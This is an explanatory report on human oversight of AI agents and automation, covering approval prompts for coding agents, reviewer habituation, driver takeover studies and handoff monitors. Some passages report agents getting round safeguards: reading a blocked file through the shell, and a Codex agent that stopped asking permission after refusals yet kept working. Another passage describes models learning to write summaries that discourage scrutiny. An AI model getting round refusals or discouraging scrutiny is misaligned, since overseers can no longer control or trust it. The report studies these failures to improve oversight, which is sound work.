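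Most agent actions also seem to do little lasting harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions on the company's public API were irreversible. A Claude model made that estimate from limited context, and the sample covers many agents besides Claude Code.

The same study suggests that experienced users supervise differently. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's messages. Anthropic takes the more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

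That is plausible, but the users' reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Watching an agent may improve its work without preventing much harm, because a person can't interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

### Why people reject plans

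Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic. That is thirteen times the refusal rate for permission prompts, so users evidently don't approve everything they are shown. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it, and many of these users probably wanted a different design and saw no danger in the one proposed.

People seem better placed to notice that an agent has misunderstood them than that a command is unsafe, because they know what they asked for but may not know what an unfamiliar command does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

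This suggests asking people about a task's goal and scope, and using software to check that each action stays within them. At the retailer, someone shown a plan to "merge all accounts that share an address" would notice the mistake, but could miss it in fifty separate merge prompts.

Timing alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The people in Yan's experiment who wrote rules also decided in advance, and they blocked less overreach than those who approved each action. Their rules covered abstract categories such as spending money, whereas a plan describes a task the user has just set.

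A good plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and warns that such shortcuts weaken oversight.

### Harm in the flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring outcomes. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was more common under manual approval (6.3% of sessions) than under the automated reviewer (2.4%). The comparison included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

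The percentages cover harm of severity 7 or more, but the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. In the manual sessions, the harmful actions presumably went ahead because the user approved them or had written a rule allowing them.

Because users chose their own mode, those who worked on live databases may have kept manual approval as a precaution. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

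Because Anthropic graded only flagged sessions, its percentages also don't show which mode had more harmful sessions overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones, perhaps because agents did more in each session when nobody had to approve their actions. At Anthropic's percentages, there would be 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under the automated reviewer, which would reverse the result. This happens whenever the systems flag automated sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions it graded.

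The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the automated reviewer prevents more harm, though it is evidence against the claim that removing prompts would greatly increase harm. A much better test would randomly assign new users to one mode or the other and grade a sample of all their sessions.

### Code reviewers who approved more over time

Anthropic's approval rates combine all users, so they can't show whether individuals change. *Habituation at the Gate* follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. These people reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's members examine before adopting them. They were judging finished work, while an approval prompt pauses an agent partway through a task.

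The rise in approvals described earlier came with shorter comments. Reviewers wrote 18.6 words per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 13.5 in the last, a fall of 28%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

Earned trust could explain this, either because the agents' code improved or because reviewers learned that it was better than they had expected. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The study argues that better code was not the cause, because approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date. That argument is fairly weak because reviewers gain experience as the months pass, which makes the two hard to separate. The study also did not measure code quality, which it acknowledges is a crucial gap.

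Workload is another possibility. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog. But pull requests may have sat waiting for most of that time, so the increase doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Slower reviews also weren't reliably more likely to end in approval.

*Habituation at the Gate* favors the reflex explanation, that people inspected less after a long run of good experiences. Its main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also began commenting less. It argues that someone with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because better code gives reviewers less to write about, and requests for changes need explaining, while approvals don't. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose under either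 explanation.

The study shows that reviewers changed, but not that they became worse at finding faults. Researchers could test for that by tracking the bugs later found in approved code, or by planting known faults and counting how many each reviewer caught. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved 42.4% of the time, far below the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review approval prompts carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

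### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overrate their own diligence.

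About three-quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining greater privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Someone who approves file reads without checking them but examines deletions will approve almost everything, and could still catch many of the obvious dangers.

Deadlines can override these habits. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." They tested the result afterwards and shipped it if it worked. Another often approved requests in a rush to finish, and a third complained of having to click something every ten seconds. A usage log records these approvals the same way as carefully considered ones. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against software that learns from repeated approvals what a user wants to allow in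 future.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve freely may run into more problems and so become aware of them, and awareness probably doesn't make people careless. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that warning staff about incidents will make them read approval prompts.

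Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of their 583 responses, most because respondents had finished too quickly.

### Unreadable prompts and refusals that don't hold

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision, and some reports involved both.

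In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the old and new words. It also included an option to allow the editing command without asking in future. Short prompts can be just as hard to judge. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

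Reports like these can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about an agent that behaved well. Also, 83 of the 290 described a flaw that had not been shown to cause harm. The reports are more useful for identifying causes of failure that usage data miss. A log would record approval of the word replacement as an ordinary yes, even if the user had no idea what the script did.

A log can also make a refusal look more effective than it was. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them.

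An agent that is denied an action often has another way to do the same thing. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the weakness was that rules on an agent's built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands. An agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could print the same file from the shell. The log would show a successful denial even though the agent had obtained the contents.

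Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user could then forbid an agent from reading a password file, or from doing anything that requires the password. For files, Zhong and colleagues propose attaching the rule to the file itself, so that the rule applies whichever command the agent uses.

### Lessons from browser warnings

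Records of browser warnings are similarly hard to interpret. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which concern the security of a connection, and 70.2% of Chrome's, as WeLiveSecurity (2013) reported. The researchers said that either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was showing too many invalid ones. The same two explanations could apply to the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts.

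Still, most people heeded the malware warnings, so users do not ignore every security message. A browser shows a malware warning because it has found a specific reason for concern, whereas an agent often asks for approval only because the action belongs to a certain category, which gives the user less reason to stop.

The design of a warning can also affect whether people follow it. Google later introduced an SSL warning for Chrome that used visual cues to steer people toward the safe choice, and the share who followed its advice rose by nearly 30 percentage points. That approach works when the software can identify the safer choice, but most approval prompts leave the decision to a person because the software can't.

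### Fewer approvals, or better support for the approver

Anthropic's remedy is to give routine approvals to an automated reviewer and leave high-stakes changes to people. OpenAI has a similar system, and Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions using it stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. The coding tool Cursor has made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats include an interruption.

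Mitchell and colleagues think the industry is neglecting the person left to oversee the agent. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" through confirmation fatigue and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators. They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired person approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, and the developer counts that approval as a success when training the next model. That model then learns to produce summaries that discourage scrutiny.

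Mitchell and colleagues suggest changing the interface, which could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that people can judge them together. They also suggest changing the job through breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They would stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve, which would address the delivery pressure that Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described. Redesigning an approval prompt cannot remove that pressure.

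Anthropic's best reply is that people can avoid added friction. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with prompts turned off, and more demanding prompts could raise that share. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted the automated reviewer because fatigue was driving its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. They also argue for their remedies without testing them, and some of their evidence about declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI.

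Mitchell and colleagues' best reply is that an automated reviewer still leaves the hardest cases to people. After repeated blocks, the software calls in a user who may not have examined a command for weeks.

Careless human approvals can also affect how companies judge an automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues measured the usability of OpenAI's reviewer partly by how often it approved actions that users had approved. If some of those approvals were mistakes, repeating them raised the reviewer's score. OpenAI tested safety separately on cases it had designed to be dangerous, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

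The two positions overlap more than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks, and limits within which an agent can act alone. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether the people who handle difficult cases need regular practice and protected time. A company could test this by giving two groups an automated reviewer for several months, adding practice and planted errors for only one group, and comparing how many dangerous actions each group caught. Neither side reports such a test.

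Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a password. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

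This can't recall an email or a refund, and it makes the final review more important, though that review may be difficult. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

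## Studies of drivers asked to take over from automation

Most experiments on how well people take over a task when automation can't continue involve cars. Records of approvals show how people judge an agent's proposals, but not how well they take over. A driver who takes over has no proposal to approve and, like the clerk who inherits the refund queue, has to work out what is happening and what to do next, but may have only seconds.

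### Who is supposed to be watching

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels, three of which matter here. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and step in whenever the system goes wrong. United Nations rules on driver assistance leave responsibility with the driver. At level 3, the driver may look away from the road, for example to watch a film, but must respond to a takeover request. At level 4, the vehicle can bring itself to safety without the driver's help.

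The retailer could supervise its refund agent in ways that resemble these levels of driving automation. An employee could watch every step, as at level 2. The agent could work alone and call a clerk when it reached its limits, as at level 3. Or a fallback procedure could automatically reverse unfinished merges and freeze the queue, as at level 4. Results from level 2 studies don't necessarily apply to level 3, or the reverse, because a level 2 driver has to notice the problem, while a level 3 driver has to catch up on what happened while they weren't watching the road.

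### A takeover from signal to steady driving

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet at 120 km/h when their level 3 car detects a crash ahead and sounds a warning. The driver looks up at the road, puts the tablet down, and moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. The driver then has to work out which lane the crash blocks, how quickly the gap is closing and whether another car is alongside. Then they have to decide whether to brake or change lanes, do it, and bring the car back to a steady speed and position.

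These steps overlap, and a driver can finish the physical ones before the mental ones. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles on takeovers and note that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. But a busy road takes longer to understand than an empty one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, warn that a signal can catch a driver's attention yet leave too little time to make sense of the situation.

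Researchers therefore measure several things:

- Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. Many researchers define that action as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.
- The time budget runs from the request to the moment the car reaches the hazard or the automation stops coping.
- Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the situation. Signs of poor quality include harsh braking, missed mirror checks and near collisions.

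At 120 km/h, a car covers 233 meters in seven seconds. A driver who has seven seconds to take over and first acts after 2.7 seconds has already traveled 90 of those meters and has 4.3 seconds left to brake or change lanes. Liang and colleagues call this remaining time the takeover buffer.

### What lengthens a takeover

The figure of 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

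The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the group averages differ from one another, so it doesn't show that nearly all drivers take over within about 5.6 seconds, two standard deviations above the mean. A group that averages three seconds may include someone who took ten. Liang and colleagues' review calls the 520 averages "takeover cases", which makes them easier to mistake for individual drivers' times.

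The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which participants saw a 60-second countdown and had little reason to hurry. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) excluded it as an outlier from their reanalysis in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, because no other average exceeded 8.7 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing drivers from different laboratories.

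| Comparison | Average effect on takeover time | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower | Five or fewer |
| Traffic nearby instead of an empty road | 0.49 seconds slower | Five or fewer |
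| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster | Six or more |
| Takeover request instead of no request | 0.58 seconds faster | Six or more |
| Request that drivers could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster | Five or fewer |

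Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating drivers' ability to respond from their motivation to do so quickly. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. The difference between ability and motivation may also be why the analysis found no consistent effect of age, although older people have slower reactions in simple tests.

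Drivers use only part of the extra warning time before they respond. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which each additional second of warning lengthened takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If that holds, extending the warning from seven seconds to ten would delay the driver's first action by 0.6 to 0.9 seconds and leave more than two additional seconds after it.

The 2.72-second average is probably too low for a driver surprised by a first request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of them had already practiced taking over. Researchers also left out drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time to average. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because the slowest responses cause collisions and the averages give little information about them.

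### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied how drivers use the time they are given to take over. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway. The participants did a distracting visual task, and the researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it asked them to take over. Then the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and the car asked them to take over. Half had five seconds before they would hit the crash, and half had seven. The middle lane was empty, so they could steer around it.

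Drivers given five seconds to take over reacted sooner than those given seven. On average, they first braked after 2.06 seconds rather than 3.10 and first steered after 2.27 seconds rather than 3.65. But three of the drivers given five seconds made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers with less time also braked more often and made fewer mirror and shoulder checks.

Only a minority of the drivers given five seconds to take over, and of those given seven, looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The others could have hit a car in their blind spot. A separate group drove the same route manually, without a warning. Peak accelerations were more than twice as high among drivers given five seconds as among the manual drivers, and three times as high among those given seven.

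The extra two seconds therefore didn't make up for having looked away. After their first action, drivers using automation who had seven seconds had slightly more time left than manual drivers who had five, but their peak acceleration was still about twice that of the manual drivers, who already knew what was around them. The samples were small, though, with five people in that manual group and 28 drivers using automation in the final analysis. The difference in peak acceleration between the five- and seven-second budgets could also have been due to chance.

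Seven seconds nevertheless became a common choice in later experiments, according to Liang and colleagues' review. Using the same interval makes studies easier to compare, but in the experiment that helped to establish it, drivers given seven seconds to take over still performed worse than people who had been driving all along.

### Why a fast response can be a poor one

Drivers took over faster in more dangerous situations in Zhang and colleagues' data, averaging 2.25 seconds when urgency was high and 3.95 seconds when it was low. A manufacturer that compared two warning systems by takeover time alone could therefore choose the one that warned drivers too late.

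Drivers may also act quickly, before they understand the scene. Someone who looks up and sees a crash ahead may brake at once because it gives them more time to think. That can be sensible on an empty road, but it endangers anyone following closely. Gold and colleagues treat heavy use of the brake as a sign that drivers had too little time, since the manual drivers braked less and more often steered around the crash.

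The quality of a takeover is harder to measure than its speed, because measures of quality can conflict. Liang and colleagues count 38 of them in the literature. One is the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle if its speed hadn't changed. A driver can score well on this measure by braking so abruptly that the ride becomes unpleasant. Researchers who use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same takeover.

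### Drivers in no hurry

Many takeovers aren't emergencies. The driver of a level 3 car may have to take over at a particular freeway exit that is known from the start of the trip. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied such takeovers with and without a secondary task. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control.

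At that speed, a car traveled about 60 meters during the fastest response and about 800 meters during the slowest. Drivers with a secondary task took longer to respond, and their response times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton conclude that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

The 25.7-second response shows that silence in the first ten or twenty seconds is weak evidence that a driver has fallen asleep. It doesn't show that anyone needed that long. Nothing was wrong, so a driver could finish reading a paragraph before taking the wheel, and the same person might have reacted to a crash in three seconds. If the car doesn't wait long enough for a response, it will sometimes stop for no reason, but if it waits too long, it may reach the exit with nobody driving.

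### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues compare the time budgets that researchers have recommended for taking over, which range from 5 to 15 seconds. The experiments used different speeds, hazards and standards of success, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows, then slowly decline once it is longer than necessary. Drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may treat it as a false alarm.

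The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the decline. The review lists eleven experiments as examples, and eight of them led to a recommendation for the longest budget tested or an even longer one. An experiment that compares only four and seven seconds can't show that twelve is too long. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable, but Yin and Pan found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The supposed decline also has more to do with comfort and efficiency than with crashes.

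One response is for the car to adapt the time budget by predicting how long this driver needs in this situation and adding a buffer for the maneuver. A driver watching the road might get eight seconds, and one holding a phone in heavy traffic might get ten. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find the right buffer by having 57 people each take over nine times in a simulator. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometer, and participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty until the car asked them to take over.

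Drivers performed best and felt most comfortable when they had a buffer of about five to six seconds left after taking over. But everyone had the same seven-second budget, so drivers could only have a six-second buffer if they took over in one second. A longer buffer may help, or people who respond quickly may simply be more alert and drive better. Separating these explanations would have required giving similar drivers different budgets.

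The faster group in Gold and colleagues' study did worse, which seems to contradict this finding, but those drivers were faster because they had less time. When everyone has seven seconds, an early response leaves more time for the maneuver. Takeover time is therefore more useful for comparing people with the same time budget than for comparing people with different ones.

The 2025 study derives a simple rule from drivers' stated preferences. The car adds 6.35 seconds if it expects the driver to take over within three seconds, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. This rule matched the preferred time budgets better than a fixed seven seconds did, with a 13% lower average error. The gain is modest, especially since the rule and the preferences apparently came from the same experiment.

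The rule also gives some slower drivers less time. A driver whom the car expects to take 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds in total, but one expected to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smoother formula would easily fix this. More importantly, nobody drove with an adaptive budget, so we don't know whether drivers would find the changing deadlines helpful or confusing. A car also can't offer nine seconds if its sensors detect the crash only six seconds ahead, unless it slows down.

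### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used real cars. Simulators let researchers show every driver the same crash, but drivers know that it can't hurt them and usually expect something to happen. Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers in real cars, recorded by four manufacturers, took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers, vehicles and hazards also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that people generally respond twice as fast on the road.

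Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled a much larger record of ordinary driving, with 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after level 2 assistance switched off. In most clips, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Wang and Zhou focused on 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle.

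The danger often grew after the driver took control. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve and roughly a quarter took more than five.

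This doesn't mean the drivers made things worse. If neither vehicle changes speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second, and braking takes a moment to reverse that. The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. They do show that danger can continue after a successful switch of control, which is easy to forget in studies that stop timing at the driver's first action.

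The moment of handover was also less distinct than it appears in a simulator's timeline. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the assistance switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This overlap is harmless in a car whose system yields to the driver, but a similar overlap at a retailer could result in a clerk and an agent both issuing the same refund.

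Wang and Zhou also examined 749 takeovers that looked especially dangerous. In 43% of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those cases, the car's recorded data on that vehicle was missing, late or inconsistent with the video. The recordings don't show why, but they give drivers a good reason to watch the road and not just the dashboard display.

The naturalistic study can't replace the simulator experiments. Its drivers were supposed to be watching and decided for themselves when to intervene, so there was no takeover request from which to measure a takeover time. They were also volunteers who shared their recordings, mostly in North America, and some contributed far more than others. Clips of takeovers can't show when someone should have intervened and didn't. To learn how long people watching a film on a real freeway take to resume driving, researchers would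 need a large record of ordinary level 3 drivers responding to takeover requests.

### What the car does if nobody answers

Some drivers will fail to take over in time, however long the time budget. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, therefore requires the car to have a plan that doesn't depend on the driver. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The original version, in effect from January 2021, limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in effect from January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

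The sequence begins when the car meets something it can't handle alone. This may be planned, such as a freeway exit, or unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. The car then issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It also shuts off films and other distractions on its own screens, which removes one cause of slow responses, but it can't stop the driver from using a phone.

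During the waiting period that follows, the car keeps driving. It must still handle hazards, and it runs the wipers, lights and windshield demister so the driver can see. The driver can override it at any time. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to resume control, according to Liang and colleagues' 2025 study. That is nearly four times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, but less than half the slowest time among Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers.

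If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimum-risk maneuver, which normally brings it to a stop on the hard shoulder, in an emergency lane or, if nothing better is available, in its own lane. Stopping reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it, and robotaxis have caused trouble by stopping in the wrong place.

Two kinds of emergency change the sequence. After a severe failure of the vehicle or its automation, the car may have to perform the minimum-risk maneuver without waiting for the driver, because it can't safely keep driving in the meantime. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes hard or swerves by itself. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent.

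A level 3 car waits a limited time for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car does something its designers chose in advance because it is relatively safe, rather than taking silence as permission to continue. The early Electric Elves agents, by contrast, either waited indefinitely or made their own choice after five minutes.

The regulation also requires a data recorder that logs how the system and the driver interact. Investigators need this record to determine whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash. If manufacturers shared the data, researchers could use it to study real level 3 takeovers.

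### What applies to software agents

People who haven't been following a task do it worse at first, even if they have the necessary skills. Gold and colleagues' participants presumably knew how to change lanes, but did it less safely after looking away from the road. A clerk who has issued refunds for years may likewise make mistakes in the first hour after taking over an agent's queue. Clicking "accept" on the handoff doesn't show that the clerk is ready, just as putting a hand on the steering wheel doesn't show that a driver is. The retailer would learn more by checking the clerk's first few decisions for duplicate payments.

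Drivers responded most slowly to silent visual signals. An email is one, so a company should ring someone's phone for an urgent handoff. Rehearsal should also help, since drivers were a second faster the second time, although that result concerns speed and not quality. People with more time often take more time, so if a clerk has until Friday and responds on Friday, the retailer shouldn't conclude that the work needed all week.

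The greatest difference from driving is that a company can often freeze an agent's task. A car at 120 km/h has to keep moving while its driver gets ready to take over, but most refunds can wait overnight. The retailer should therefore usually stop the agent before looking for a clerk. Exceptions, such as a half-finished merge, need a fallback procedure much like the minimum-risk maneuver.

A person taking over from an AI agent may also need hours, rather than the seconds a driver needs. A driver can see most of what matters through the windshield and rarely needs to know how the car got there. But a clerk can't find fifty wrongly merged households by looking at the next refund, and has to go through the history of the accounts.

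The takeover times from driving research, measured in seconds, therefore don't apply to the clerk, but the method of setting a time budget does. Suppose the retailer's billing run starts at 6 p.m. and would charge the wrong people. Clerks take two hours on average to understand what the agent did, but slower ones take three, and correcting the accounts takes another 90 minutes. If the retailer plans for the average, it will ask for help at 2:30, and a slower clerk will finish an hour after the billing run has started, so it should ask by 1:30. If it discovers the problem at 4:00, even an average clerk won't finish in time, and the retailer should postpone the billing run.

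## Tests of handing control to another program

A clerk may need hours to catch up with an agent's work, but another program can take over at once. Researchers can also make several copies of a half-finished task, hand one to a second program and let the original agent continue with another. They can then see what would have happened without the handoff, which they can't learn from recordings of drivers.

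### Failure risk and intervention value

A common rule is to hand off when the estimated chance that the agent will fail crosses a threshold. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang and colleagues argue that this covers only half of the decision. They separate two quantities:

- Failure risk is the chance that the task fails if the agent continues.
- Intervention value is the expected outcome of intervening minus the expected outcome of letting the agent continue.

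Two example cases have the same risk score, 0.82, but call for different actions. In Case A, handing control to another program can still rescue the task. In Case B, the task can no longer succeed whoever acts next, so quitting is best.

Their scoring system gives 1 point for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for quitting, then subtracts 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. Suppose the agent would fail after five more steps and score −1.05. In Case A, the successor would finish the task in ten steps and score 0.85, so the intervention value is 1.90. In Case B, the successor would fail after ten steps and score −1.15, which is worse than continuing and much worse than quitting.

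The refund agent could be in either position. A clerk can sort out the records if the agent has confused the two J. Morenos but hasn't paid anyone. But if it has deleted the only evidence of which customer paid twice, the clerk won't be able to tell who is owed the refund either.

The earlier rule for giving the refund queue to a clerk did not account for how badly the agent had damaged the records, because it used the same error rate for the clerk in every case.

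### Training a monitor on the results of handoffs

Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to do chores, such as heating an object and putting it away. Small AI models did the chores, and a planner built into the simulation could take over from them. The researchers replayed each run to a chosen point, and from there tried letting the agent continue, handing control to the planner, and quitting.

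They used the results to train monitors that choose an option without trying it first. In the main comparison, every monitor received the same 26 facts about the run so far, such as the number of steps taken and the agent's stated confidence. The monitors differed only in what they were trained to predict. One predicted whether the agent would fail, and another predicted the score after a handoff.

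The researchers measured regret, the amount by which the chosen option scored less than the best one available at that point. Average regret was 0.51 for the monitor trained on failures and 0.09 for the one trained on handoffs. A monitor trained on the scores of both handing off and continuing did slightly better, at 0.07. The difference between those two scores isn't enough to pick the best option, because a handoff can score higher than continuing but lower than quitting.

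The failure predictions were reasonably accurate. But among the points with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two groups were mixed along the whole range. Better calibration would make a predicted 80% chance of failure come true eight times in ten, but it can't separate the two groups because it changes the scores without changing their order. Zhang and colleagues cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, and the decisions based on it didn't improve.

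They then ran 300 new chores with a more realistic successor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Rule for handing off | Chores handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
| When failure looks likely | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| When the expected outcome is better | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |

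The last rule produced the most successes and required fewer handoffs than the failure rule. It also did better than handing off every chore, so handing off early to the stronger model was evidently not always best.

The best rule's average score was only slightly higher than the −0.01 that quitting every chore after one step would have scored. The last two rules also differed in more than their training target, and the test didn't separate the benefit of better handoffs from the benefit of better decisions to quit.

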